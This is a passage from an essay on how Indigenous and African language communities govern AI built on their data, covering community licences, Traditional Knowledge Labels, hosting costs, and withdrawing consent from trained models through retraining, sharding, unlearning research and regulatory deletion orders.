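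Te Hiku calls the licence a living document and expects to revise it. That suits a guardian better than a user who has built a school course on the service and would like notice of new terms. Te Hiku also keeps copyright in the wording, so other communities need approval to reuse it. One New Zealand government lab has obtained that approval, and Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes the licence the default for Māori cultural content. Others may wait longer, because Te Hiku warns in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team cannot answer every request and puts Indigenous communities first. It also links to a guide for communities that want to write their own licence.

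### Licences that charge some users and not others

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) makes a dataset's terms depend on where the user is. Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino led its design for African language data. Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income may use, change and share the data if they credit the source and share their own versions on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first give a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses. *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026) gives non-monetary examples, such as computing time, training or a role in the project.

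So far the licence has one significant user, a speech dataset in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. The dataset's creators chose the licence themselves in workshops. Tarkowski's report is sympathetic to the licence, and the Mozilla Foundation, parts of which supported the licence's development, commissioned it. The report still points out that the licence barely defines the benefit, and that a large Chinese AI company owes nothing because China is not classed as high-income.

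Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, present the approach as one others could copy. It would need changes for most of the peoples discussed so far, because Māori, First Nations and Sámi all live in high-income countries. A Māori radio station that wanted to use the Dholuo recordings would therefore have the same obligations as Microsoft.

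The Esethu licence, which NOODL partly inspired, lets anyone use the data for research. Commercial users need a separate agreement, which is free only for African businesses. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) counts a business as African if it has its registration and headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The first test might let a multinational qualify by opening a subsidiary in Nairobi.

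All commercial income must pay for more data in isiXhosa, a South African language, or in another African language if the parties agree. The first dataset has ten hours of speech from eight speakers, who were each paid a fair rate. Training on it cut an existing recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand ten hours to 893 within a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20% a quarter. At the original cost per hour, that would pay for about 1.6 extra hours in the year:

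3 × 0.1 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) ≈ 1.6

The projection must therefore depend on much cheaper recording or much higher income. A community can still tie income to new recordings, but it should not base its budget on the 893 hours.

NOODL and Esethu are licences for datasets. It is uncertain whether a duty to share adapted versions extends to a model trained on the data, for the same reasons courts disagree about whether a model's weights are a copy of its training data. A community that wants to govern the adapter should name it in the licence, as Te Hiku does.

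### Labels

Many communities cannot license anything because somebody else holds the copyright. Local Contexts, an organisation that began developing licences for traditional knowledge in 2008, reports in *TK Licenses* that this was its partners' most urgent problem. Communities can use its Traditional Knowledge Labels without holding the copyright. A community uses these digital tags to state where material came from and how people should treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have put them on wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress.

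Kukutai points out that the labels inform people but do not bind them. A librarian who wants to do the right thing can follow them, but a company can still copy the audio and discard the tags. Communities can also use labels to invite people in, not just to warn them off. A related set for biological data includes labels showing that a community is open to collaboration or to commercial use.

In a retrieval store, a "restricted" label can also control access if the software checks it before fetching a passage. With an adapter, the archive has to apply the restrictions before training.

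### Does anyone enforce these terms?

Tarkowski asks what recourse a community would have if a company broke NOODL's terms, but gives no example of a community that has tried to enforce them. Suppose a company trained a model on the ten hours of isiXhosa along with thousands of hours of other speech. The dataset's stewards would first have to prove it, probably from training records that only the company holds. Then they would have to pay lawyers, perhaps in another country.

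Controlling access costs less than enforcing a licence in court. Te Hiku can cancel a user's token in a minute, without a judge's approval. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts decisions such as withholding weights as instruments of governance, alongside licences. For a community with little money, such decisions are probably the better instrument. The licence would still state the rules and give the community grounds to sue the few users worth suing.

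### The case for open release

Supporters of openness would publish the adapter for anyone to download. Outside developers could then build it into keyboards, school software and screen readers, and a speaker in a distant city could use it without asking permission. If the small organisation running it lost its grant and its only engineer, a private adapter might disappear, but other people would still have copies of a public one. For such reasons, some advocates saw the NOODL licence as fencing off a commons, Tarkowski reports.

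Te Hiku replies that opening everything equally mainly helps those who already have money and computers. Tarkowski adds that a large company can turn an open dataset into a product before local developers have found the funds to start, leaving them no market.

That argument favours the developer more than the speaker. A teenager who gets a working Dholuo voice assistant this year may not mind that it came from California. But tighter terms don't always mean less sharing. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that translated more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but could not release them because it found no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made the data.

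The survival argument is the hardest to answer, and Te Hiku's reply does not address it. A community can answer it without publishing anything by leaving an encrypted copy with a second steward, such as a neighbouring people's archive, with written instructions for opening it if the first steward closes. It should also decide in advance whether the successor may run the adapter or only keep it. For an everyday spelling tool with no stories in it, open release is simpler, and I see little against it.

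### Hosting, export and the retirement of a base model

At Papawai Marae, a communal meeting ground in New Zealand's Wairarapa region, people are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist who works with them, says companies will otherwise sell Māori knowledge back to Māori (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Self-hosting keeps the questions, logs and weights in one building that the community controls. The community must also deal with power cuts, burst pipes and security updates, so it needs a backup elsewhere.

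A vendor takes over most of that work, but not every vendor lets customers download a fine-tune. Even a downloaded adapter is of little use if the base model is closed, because the community has no model to load it onto. The archive should therefore check that it can export the fine-tune and lawfully obtain the base model.

This becomes urgent when a company retires a base model. The adapter cannot simply move to the replacement. If the old model's tables were 4,096 numbers wide and the new ones are 5,120, the adapter's update will not even fit. If the sizes happen to match, the new model's numbers still came from a different training run, and adding the old adjustments would probably damage it. The three additions in the invented archive would fare as follows:

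- **The glossary prompt** moves in minutes, though someone should check that the new model follows it.
- **The retrieval store** keeps all its passages and labels. The software needs to recompute the 10,000 embeddings only if the embedding model changes too.
- **The adapter** needs new training on the original interviews, followed by new tests.

Besides the adapter, a steward needs the training texts, the permissions attached to them, the training settings and a set of test questions. If the base model is open-weight, the steward can also keep a copy of it, which the maker may stop supporting but can't switch off.

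Communities that wanted this independence used to have to accept much worse models. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model is now about three months behind the best closed ones, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind. Neither delay matters much to a language project that will run for decades. The comparison makes self-hosting look slightly better than it is, since the leading open models are probably too large for one office computer, and general benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in a small language.

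### Ostrom's principles applied to Te Hiku

Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics, studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had managed well for generations, although economists had long expected people who share a resource to ruin it by each taking a little more than their share. She identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to have in common. Copying a recording does not deplete it the way fishing depletes a lake, but storing, checking and defending recordings uses up people's time, which is why Garrido-Merchán considers the principles relevant to AI. Te Hiku is a good test of the principles because its licences are public.

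| Principle | What Te Hiku does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The licences name the data, models and tools. The station belongs to five iwi, though many volunteers probably belong to others | Partly met |
| Rules that suit local conditions and ask users to give as well as take | Māori custom governs access, and benefits go back into the language | Met |
| Affected people can help change the rules | Trustees represent the five iwi, but the licences give other contributors no vote | Partly met |
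| Monitors who answer to the members | Staff can see who uses the online service, but not what happens on a phone | Partly met |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | Te Hiku can cut off a user; the licences set no smaller penalties | Weak |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | The licences describe none | Weak |
| Governments accept the right to organise | The state funds Te Hiku and a government lab uses its licence, but New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law | Mostly met |
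| Larger systems organised in layers | Each iwi station controls its own material in a shared app | Met |

The two weak results would be easy to fix. A student who carelessly puts ten transcripts in a public dataset should get a warning and a chance to remove them, while a company that harvests thousands should lose access at once. If the licence set out these steps and named someone outside Te Hiku to hear complaints, users would know what to expect and small disputes would be less likely to become public quarrels.

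Distance is a bigger problem for the third principle. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* reports that 84% of the five iwi's members live outside the Far North. They can listen online, but those in Auckland would have a long drive to a meeting in Kaitāia.

Ostrom's checklist is also limited here because the herders and fishers she studied mostly had to restrain each other. A man who let too many cows onto the pasture had to face his neighbours. Te Hiku worries mainly about overseas companies that aren't members and don't care what people in Kaitāia think of them. Good internal rules will keep its members' trust but won't deter those companies.

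### The UNESCO, Microsoft and GovLab incubator

A data commons is a collection that a community governs jointly and lets others use on agreed terms. In June 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a data-governance research group, invited applications to a programme for Indigenous language and culture commons. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes six months of workshops and mentoring for five or six teams, who then present their proposals to possible funders. An earlier competition for all kinds of data commons drew more than 175 entries, so demand far exceeds the places available.

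The programme trains people to design a commons but does not create one. This training is useful because many groups have recordings but no plan for governing them. Paying for long-term hosting is a harder problem, which the programme leaves to funders who have not yet made any commitment.

The organisers have taken some care over trust. They promise in the New Commons Incubator application form not to collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities, and to delete applications within two months of choosing the teams. Indigenous experts judge the entries. But the documents are inconsistent about who may apply. The announcement requires projects to be Indigenous-led, while the form also admits non-Indigenous applicants who work closely with a community and have a letter to prove it. An Indigenous applicant must have a letter from an institution, but a letter showing the community's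 support is optional. A well-connected individual could therefore enter with a university's backing and little support from their community.

*Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, reports concerns raised at the project's own webinar that a uniform model of governance becomes a means of pressure from above, and that large institutions need to "walk the talk". Ramya Chandrasekhar and Renata Ávila, whom Tarkowski cites, use the term "commonswashing" for the way closed AI systems absorb resources that communities in poorer countries made for everyone. They were not writing about the incubator, but its teams should ask about this risk when a sponsor sells AI. Microsoft could address it by funding hosting that the teams choose and control, while making no claim on the data.

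### Logs, benefits and bills

A steward needs a log of who used the model, when, and which passages the search fetched. The steward could then quickly spot someone trying to copy the whole archive, because ordinary users do not fetch hundreds of different passages in an evening. The wording of questions is more sensitive, since a teenager may ask about something they would never raise with family. The archive could delete the wording after 30 days, keep the passage numbers for longer, and require two trustees to approve any search of the log for a named person.

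Income is hard to divide fairly. If a company pays $20,000 a year to use the archive's store, an equal division gives each family $2,000. Paying by the number of passages fetched, which the store can count, would reward families with popular stories and pay nothing for restricted ones, so a family short of money would have a reason to lift a restriction. NOODL's promoters encourage dataset makers to record each contributor's percentage share. This works for a recording project with a clear list of tasks, but less well for stories that several families tell. A common fund for new recordings and language classes avoids most of these disputes, provided that speakers were paid fairly for their time at the start.

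In many years the archive will have bills but no income. Suppose it runs one computer that draws 300 watts day and night, or 2,628 kilowatt-hours a year. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $790. Replacing a $4,000 machine every four years adds $1,000 a year. An engineer working one day a week at $600 a day costs $31,200, about 95% of the $33,000 total. Donated servers and free cloud credits, which companies like to offer, would therefore cover at most about 5% of the bill.

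Te Hiku works on a much larger scale. The seven-year, $13 million grant reported in RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019) averages nearly $1.9 million a year and is almost over. *$48m boost for Māori broadcasting* (Paewai, 2026) reports that the government's 2026 budget set aside $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting, partly to replace funding that was about to expire. Te Māngai Pāho, the Māori broadcasting funder, also lists up to $850,000 for Te Hiku's regional news service. But money for radio and news does not necessarily pay for engineers. Any community that appoints a steward should ask where the salary will come from in the year after the first grant ends.

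## Can permission be withdrawn after a model has been trained?

Suppose that one of the ten families in the invented archive withdraws its 50 interviews a year after the university trained the adapter, and that it has the right to do so. The family could be asking for any of four things:

- **Stop future training.** The university leaves the interviews out of later models but goes on running the present one.
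- **Stop use.** It switches off whatever draws on the interviews but may keep the files.
- **Delete the artefact.** It destroys the passages, the adapter and every copy it holds.
- **Remove the influence.** Any model that stays in service is one that the university could have trained without the interviews.

A university that promises only "deletion" could delete the transcripts and keep the adapter, or delete the adapter and later train another from the same transcripts. Returning the transcripts, as universities returned blood samples, guarantees none of the four.

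### What the university can do with each addition

Permission is easiest to withdraw for the glossary prompt. The model reads the prompt again in every conversation, and the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the family's entries stop having any effect once someone deletes them from the file.

The family's text makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 passages in the retrieval store. Deleting it takes a minute, but copies remain elsewhere. The index still holds the embeddings, and some databases only hide a deleted entry until someone rebuilds the index. A cache may hold saved answers to common questions. The logs contain passages that the software sent to the model, and an outside host may have its own logs. If the university keeps nightly backups for 90 days, the last backup copy disappears on day 90. Until then, restoring an old backup would bring the passages back, so staff need to keep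 a list of the deleted passage numbers and repeat the deletions after any restoration.

If one of the ten families withdraws permission, the university can switch off the adapter in seconds, but the other nine then lose a tool they still want. To keep a model for them, the university has to remove one family's influence from weights that all ten families' interviews helped to set. The same is true of a full fine-tune, although its files are larger. In both cases, the university also has to delete the versions saved partway through training.

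A model that another company trained on the chatbot's answers is out of the university's reach. Retraining the adapter changes nothing in it.

| Addition | Stop future training | Stop use | Delete the artefact | Remove the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary prompt | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, apart from copies that users made | Yes, by deleting the entries |
| Retrieval store | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, once caches, logs and backups are clear | Yes, by deleting the passages and their embeddings |
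| Adapter | Yes | Yes, if nobody else has the file | Yes, for the university's own copies | Only by retraining, or approximately by unlearning |
| Full fine-tune | Yes | Yes, if nobody else has the file | Yes, for the university's own copies | As for the adapter, at greater cost |
| Model trained on outputs | Only by cutting off the supply of answers | Only if its owner agrees or a court orders it | Same | Same, and the owner may not know which answers to remove |

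### Retraining from scratch

The surest way to remove a family's influence is to delete its interviews, return to the original base model and train a new adapter on the other 450. The withdrawn interviews cannot affect the new adapter's weights because it was never trained on them.

For a small adapter this is cheap. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The remaining interviews come to about 5.4 million tokens, so three passes with an 8-billion-weight model take

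3 × 6 × 8,000,000,000 × 5,400,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would train the new adapter in a little over two hours. Having fluent speakers test it would take longer and probably cost more. A company that makes base models, by contrast, will not repeat a training run on trillions of tokens for one family. Researchers who study how to make models forget data are mostly looking for shortcuts for such companies, and an archive that has kept its training files may not need those shortcuts.

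### Sharded training

The best-known shortcut that keeps the certainty of retraining comes from Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into separate groups, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange between them.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save the model before each new slice.
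4. To answer a question, run all the models and combine their answers, by a vote or by averaging their probabilities.
5. When someone withdraws an item, find its shard, return to the last version saved before that item came in, and retrain from there.

Suppose the archive had cleared all 500 interviews for training and the university had split them into ten shards of 50, each with its own adapter. If each shard held one family's interviews, a family's withdrawal would affect only one adapter. If the family withdrew all 50 interviews, the university would delete that adapter and have nothing to retrain. If it withdrew only five, the university would retrain the adapter on the other 45.

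If the university had assigned interviews to shards at random, each shard would hold about five from that family. Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected amount of data to retrain on when K items out of N leave at once from S shards:

E = N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

With N = 500, S = 10 and K = 50, this comes to 500 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) − 50, or about 447 of the 450 remaining interviews, so almost all of the benefit is lost.

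Sharding by family helps only when family members withdraw together. If ten speakers scattered across the archive withdraw at once, the formula predicts retraining on about 316 of the remaining 490 interviews, or 64%. In the original experiments, sharding no longer had an advantage once requests exceeded three times the number of shards. Dividing each shard into five slices saves a little more, since withdrawing one interview then takes on average 73% of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard.

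Splitting the data into shards lowers accuracy because each model is trained on less of it. With 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks, but by 19.45 points on ImageNet, a hard test of recognising objects in photographs. The loss was smaller when the researchers started from a model already trained on a related task. With ten shards, the model's first choice was correct about four percentage points less often.

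An archive also starts from a trained base model, so the smaller loss is the closer comparison, but labelling a photograph is much easier than writing a paragraph. An adapter trained on only one family's 300,000 words may write the language badly, and averaging the output of ten such adapters need not produce good writing. The system would also have to run all ten for every answer. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers sharding rarely practical for large language models because it needs special training software and much more storage. Storage is hardly a problem here, since ten 100-megabyte adapters take up one gigabyte. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes a version for recommendation systems that retrains only the affected adapters, and finds that it generalises poorly.

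The university could also put the people most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. When Bourtoule and colleagues did this, they had to retrain on less data, and accuracy was about one point lower. They warn that this grouping may be unfair, since people whom a system treats badly have more reason to leave it. In the archive, the model would work least well on the speech of the most hesitant families.

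For 500 interviews, I think it is better to train one adapter and fully retrain it after each withdrawal. Sharding would become attractive if the collection grew a hundredfold or people withdrew every week.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen data without starting again. Most need two collections: a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds what it should keep. In a common version, the software adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

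L = log p(forget answers) − λ log p(retain answers)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the answers, and λ sets the weight of the retain set. Lowering L makes the forget answers less likely and the retain answers more likely. Ideally, the result would match a model retrained without the forget set.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an unlearning method that came close to removing the influence of five people from a speech recogniser trained on 100 English speakers. A separate classifier tried to tell from the recogniser's internal numbers whether a person had been in the training data. Its score for the five speakers was 60.1% before unlearning and 52.6% afterwards, compared with 52.7% for a recogniser retrained without them. The word error rate on their speech rose only from 8.9% to 9.6%. A cruder method raised that error rate to 99.6%,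 making the recogniser useless for those speakers, and the classifier could still pick them out. An archive with a speech tool should insist that members who withdraw their recordings can still use it. The experiment used clear, read English and a simple classifier, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

Removing what a person said from a model seems harder than removing the sound of their voice. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the same claims in computer science papers and had OLMo-3-7B unlearn one set. The model's rate of exact answers fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on that set, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other. This means the model had mostly lost its answers to particular questions while retaining the claims behind them.

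Stronger forgetting also reduced the model's general knowledge. In a test on medical papers, one method cut Llama 3 8B's exact answers on the targeted questions from 71.9% to 26.7%, and on the reworded ones from 56.5% to 15.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 64.8% to 47.3%.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six unlearning methods on three models and found that the results varied widely with how they questioned the models. One method cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 59% on direct questions, but by only 28% on questions that required reasoning backwards to the same fact. If a tester for the archive asks where a certain grave lies and gets no answer, that does not show that the model has forgotten, because the answer may come out when someone asks which hill the family avoids.

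Withdrawal is also difficult because a model that has unlearned a fact in one language may still give it in another. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about 200 fictional people in eight languages, then had it unlearn some of them in all eight. When they removed 1% of the facts, those that the model no longer gave in one language survived in another 15% of the time on average. This rose to 37% when they removed 3% of the facts, and was 31% when they removed 5%. At 3%, facts lost in English survived in another language 17% of the time, compared with 44% for facts lost in Tamil or Hebrew.

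Other researchers made models unlearn material in one language and then tested the others. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that the effect stayed mostly in that language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting often carried over at least in part. These results are compatible, because partial transfer can still leave much of the material retrievable in other languages. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), Qwen2.5 generally forgot better in languages with plenty of text, while Gemma 3 showed no consistent pattern. A community should therefore test in its own language and every other language its members use, and should expect forgetting to be difficult in its own.

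Information that a model seems to have forgotten may also return. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a little further training often restored a model's original behaviour, which suggests that the unlearning methods had suppressed the information without erasing it. They found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, so better methods may come. For now, a university that uses unlearning to remove a family's interviews from an adapter, and later updates the adapter, could accidentally restore some of the knowledge.

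### What policymakers expect of unlearning

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 37 computer scientists and lawyers argue that much of the confusion comes from using the word "unlearning" for two different aims (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). Removal takes the effect of training data out of a model, while suppression makes certain outputs less likely. Suppression does not achieve removal, because the information may still be in the weights. If a family's complaint is that the university used its interviews without consent, making a chatbot decline to discuss them does not remedy that.

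Removing data from the training set doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing similar content either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's own photographs of the character. In the archive, an adapter retrained without one family's recordings could still reproduce that family's version of a story if their cousins had told it too. The family would have to say whether it wants only its recordings withdrawn or also wants the story kept out of the model's output, which would need the cousins' agreement.

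Preventing a model from repeating something usually requires a filter, and a filter has to recognise what it blocks. To stop a chatbot from telling a restricted story, the operator may need to keep a description of that story, which could be what the family wants deleted. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) deals with a similar problem in synthetic speech. Some models can copy a voice from a short sample, so deleting a speaker's recordings does not prevent imitation. The researchers want the model to answer in a different voice when it receives a sample from someone it should forget, so it must still be able to recognise that person.

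A defender of unlearning could fairly reply that the law often requires only reasonable efforts. Bogen and colleagues accept this, and think that suppression may be enough for some legal purposes. They also consider it an extreme reading of European privacy law to require deleting a whole model because one person asked. Their argument is strongest against companies that train on the whole web and cannot find all the relevant data. An archive with a list of 500 interviews can find all of them and can afford to retrain, so it has little reason to accept suppression in place of removal.

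Proving that data has been removed is a separate problem, because two training runs on the same data can give different weights, so nobody can tell by inspecting an adapter that a family's interviews are absent. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest operator and suggest that auditors could check its code. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which the weights after deletion must be bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate reference run. This requires the operator to record exactly how it trained the model, which is easier for a small adapter.

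### FlexOlmo

Another approach keeps each owner's contribution separate from the beginning. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *FlexOlmo*, working mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner freezes a copy of this model, trains an extra module beside it on private data, and shares only the module. The frozen copy gives all the modules a common reference, so modules from owners who never met can work together.

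In the combined model, a component called a router decides for each token which modules to use. The output of a layer is

y = Σ pᵢ Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is what module i computes from the input x, and pᵢ is the share the router gives it. To withdraw, the owner has the operator take out module i and its entry in the router. Its term drops out of the sum, and no other module needs retraining.

Shi and colleagues tested this with seven collections that stood in for private data, including news, code and Reddit posts. They report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but the overall averages they list, 42.4 for the public model and 52.4 for the full version, differ by only about 24%. In a smaller version with four modules, FlexOlmo's separate training scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data together with twice the computation. When they removed the news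 module, the model got worse at writing news but performed about the same on most other tasks.

The FlexOlmo researchers also measured how much training text could be extracted from a module in use. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that module included. It was 0.1% for a public model not trained on the data, because some openings have only one likely continuation. This matters for withdrawal because anyone who used the model before an owner left may have kept its output. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differentially private training.

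The guarantee covers only a module's own weights. Shi and colleagues describe an optional step that tunes the router after merging, using public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data. If the operator did this, a faint trace of the choice of documents could remain in the router after the module is removed, so the operator should repeat the tuning. The design also has no effect on copies of the module that someone else has kept.

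Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times the size of the archive, so ten families could not copy the method directly. They could use adapters instead. One shared adapter would learn everyday language from interviews whose speakers expect to keep their permission in place, and each family's stories would go in the retrieval store under that family's label, where they are simple to delete. This would let families withdraw their stories effectively, but the model would lose some of the storytellers' style.

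### Orders to delete models

Regulators have already made companies destroy models. The best-known early case concerned Everalbum, a Californian company with a photo storage app. According to JD Supra, it developed facial recognition using faces from its users' pictures and publicly available images. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. The company had closed the app the year before, so users didn't lose a service because of the order.

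The FTC imposed the same remedy in 2022, when WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. WW also paid $1.5 million. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its shop surveillance system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The duty to tell third parties is the most useful to a community because it extends to material held by others.

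In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator also ordered Alipay to destroy a customer scoring model built on data from Kakao Pay's users. In its $1.5 billion settlement with authors that year, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not its models.

All these cases concerned data that a company had allegedly obtained or kept wrongfully. None gave a right of recall to people who agreed freely and later changed their minds, like the family in the example. European privacy law comes closer. A person may withdraw consent at any time and then ask for erasure, though what the organisation did before the withdrawal remains lawful. Whether erasure extends to a trained model is still disputed.

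The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, addressed part of this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. An adapter that reproduces interviews would plainly fail this test. The Board also said that if a developer processed data unlawfully, regulators may impose a fine, order the erasure of part of the dataset or, where that is proportionate, order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself.

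These rules protect living individuals. They give the community no collective claim, and they do not cover the 40 speakers who have died, except where an interview is also about a living relative. A contract has to provide these missing protections.

### Copies already released

If the university had published the adapter and 300 people had downloaded it, the family could not get those copies back. The university could take down the file to stop new downloads and ask the 300 people to delete their copies, which some would do.

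A community that releases an adapter under a standard open licence may be unable to withdraw permission later. The Creative Commons licences and Apache 2.0 are irrevocable for anyone who keeps to their terms, so a person who has already downloaded the adapter can lawfully keep using it. A community licence can instead provide that permission ends on notice, which at least makes later use a breach. Supporters of open release rightly argue that nobody will build a school dictionary on software that its maker can recall. But a community should use permanent terms only for material whose contributors have accepted that they cannot later withdraw their permission.

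Kimmich's *Sovereign by Design* treats revocation, the right to opt in and out, as a dimension of sovereignty. It recommends attaching consent tokens, machine-readable permissions that software can look up before each use, to data. Cancelling a token in the archive's store would block 1,000 passages at once, but it would not stop people from using an adapter they had already downloaded, because the adapter can run without checking the token.

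### People who depend on the tool

A teacher may have built a year of lessons around the chatbot, and a learner in a distant city may have no one else to practise with. The other nine families agreed to share their interviews partly because they expected a working tool. All of them can argue that permission is of little use to them if it might end tomorrow, and that one family should not be able to shut down a chatbot that hundreds of people rely on.

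Users' dependence on the tool is a good reason to handle a withdrawal carefully but a poor reason to refuse it. Dependence grows as the tool succeeds, so if it could cancel the right to withdraw, families would lose that right just when the tool had become popular enough to worry them. The conflict is also smaller than it looks if the university can retrain the model in an afternoon, since users would lose one family's stories and keep the rest.

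A 90-day notice period would give users time to adapt: the university could train and test a replacement, and the teacher could finish the term. But if the family is withdrawing permission because the chatbot has revealed a restricted story, letting it keep answering for 90 days would be intolerable, so a notice period needs an emergency exception.

Permission can be given with an expiry date. If it lasts three years unless the family renews it, users know from the start how long they can rely on it, and a family that has lost touch does not have to act to end it. The risk is that permission for a good tool lapses because nobody organised the renewals. Once the file has been downloaded, the expiry date also depends on the people who hold copies choosing to stop using them.

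Leased access means users send questions to a server and never receive the weights. Of these arrangements, only leased access makes it physically possible to stop all use. Te Hiku offers its speech recogniser this way. But users need an internet connection and must trust the steward with their questions. The archive would do best to combine leased access with three-year permissions and 90 days' notice, but immediate suspension for restricted knowledge.

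### Clauses for a revocation agreement

An agreement between the archive and the university would need at least these clauses:

1. **Material.** It names the transcripts, passages, embeddings, caches, backups, logs, adapters, merged models, saved training versions and any text generated for further training.
2. **Effect.** For each item, it states whether withdrawal stops future training, stops use, requires deletion or requires removal of the influence.
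3. **Notice.** It names who may withdraw, for which interviews, and who at the university must act. The family need not give reasons.
4. **Deadlines.** For example, the university suspends restricted material within 24 hours, clears the live store within a week, and replaces the adapter and clears the backups within 90 days.
5. **Method.** The university retrains from the untouched base model. Unlearning or a filter may serve as a stopgap but does not count as removal unless the family accepts it.
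6. **Records.** The university keeps the list of interviews behind each model, the training settings, and a register of copies.
7. **Proof.** It gives the community the training log of the replacement. Speakers whom the family accepts test it, in every language the tool uses and with questions that approach the subject indirectly.
8. **Other holders.** Anyone who receives the material accepts the same duties, and the university passes on each notice. Nobody trains another model on the outputs without permission.
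9. **Cost.** The university sets aside money for at least one retraining a year, so that a family never has to pay to leave.
10. **Default.** If the university misses a deadline, it switches the adapter off until it has complied.
11. **Limits.** Before anyone records an interview, the archive explains in the speaker's own language what withdrawal cannot undo, including answers that people have saved and copies that others have downloaded.

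## What would it take for a model to be aligned with the community?

A community could hold the adapter, approve every training run and keep the right to withdraw, and still have a chatbot that gets the community's stories wrong. A model is aligned with a community to the extent that its behaviour meets the community's standards, as judged by the community. Alignment has four requirements: the model's answers must be accurate by those standards, it must follow the community's rules on who may know what, it must serve purposes the community chose, and someone must be accountable for its mistakes.

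### How a fluent model can fail

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ChatGPT answer about Captain Cook and Hawaiʻi. The answer describes how Hawaiians at first welcomed Cook, tensions grew, and the visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. It leaves out that Cook tried to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the island's ruling chief, and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A teacher in Hawaiʻi could reasonably mark the answer wrong for these omissions, even though none of its sentences is false.

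Accuracy does not help a model meet the second requirement. Suppose a twelve-year-old boy asks the invented archive's chatbot about a ceremony that only initiated men may hear of. An accurate description would do more harm than a wrong one. Vaughan and Woolagoodja, in *AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, describe work on the records of the Wororra people in Western Australia. They found that general-purpose AI has no concept of knowledge restricted by gender, age or ceremonial authority. A current model can discuss such rules in general, but it has no information about which of them apply to a given story or who is typing.

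A model can be accurate and discreet and still serve the wrong purpose. Even a Guarani Mbya translator that made no errors and revealed nothing sacred would have exposed the students' private talk in online games. In the invented archive, a mining company's consultants might use a chatbot built for language learners to write their report on a river without visiting the people who live there.

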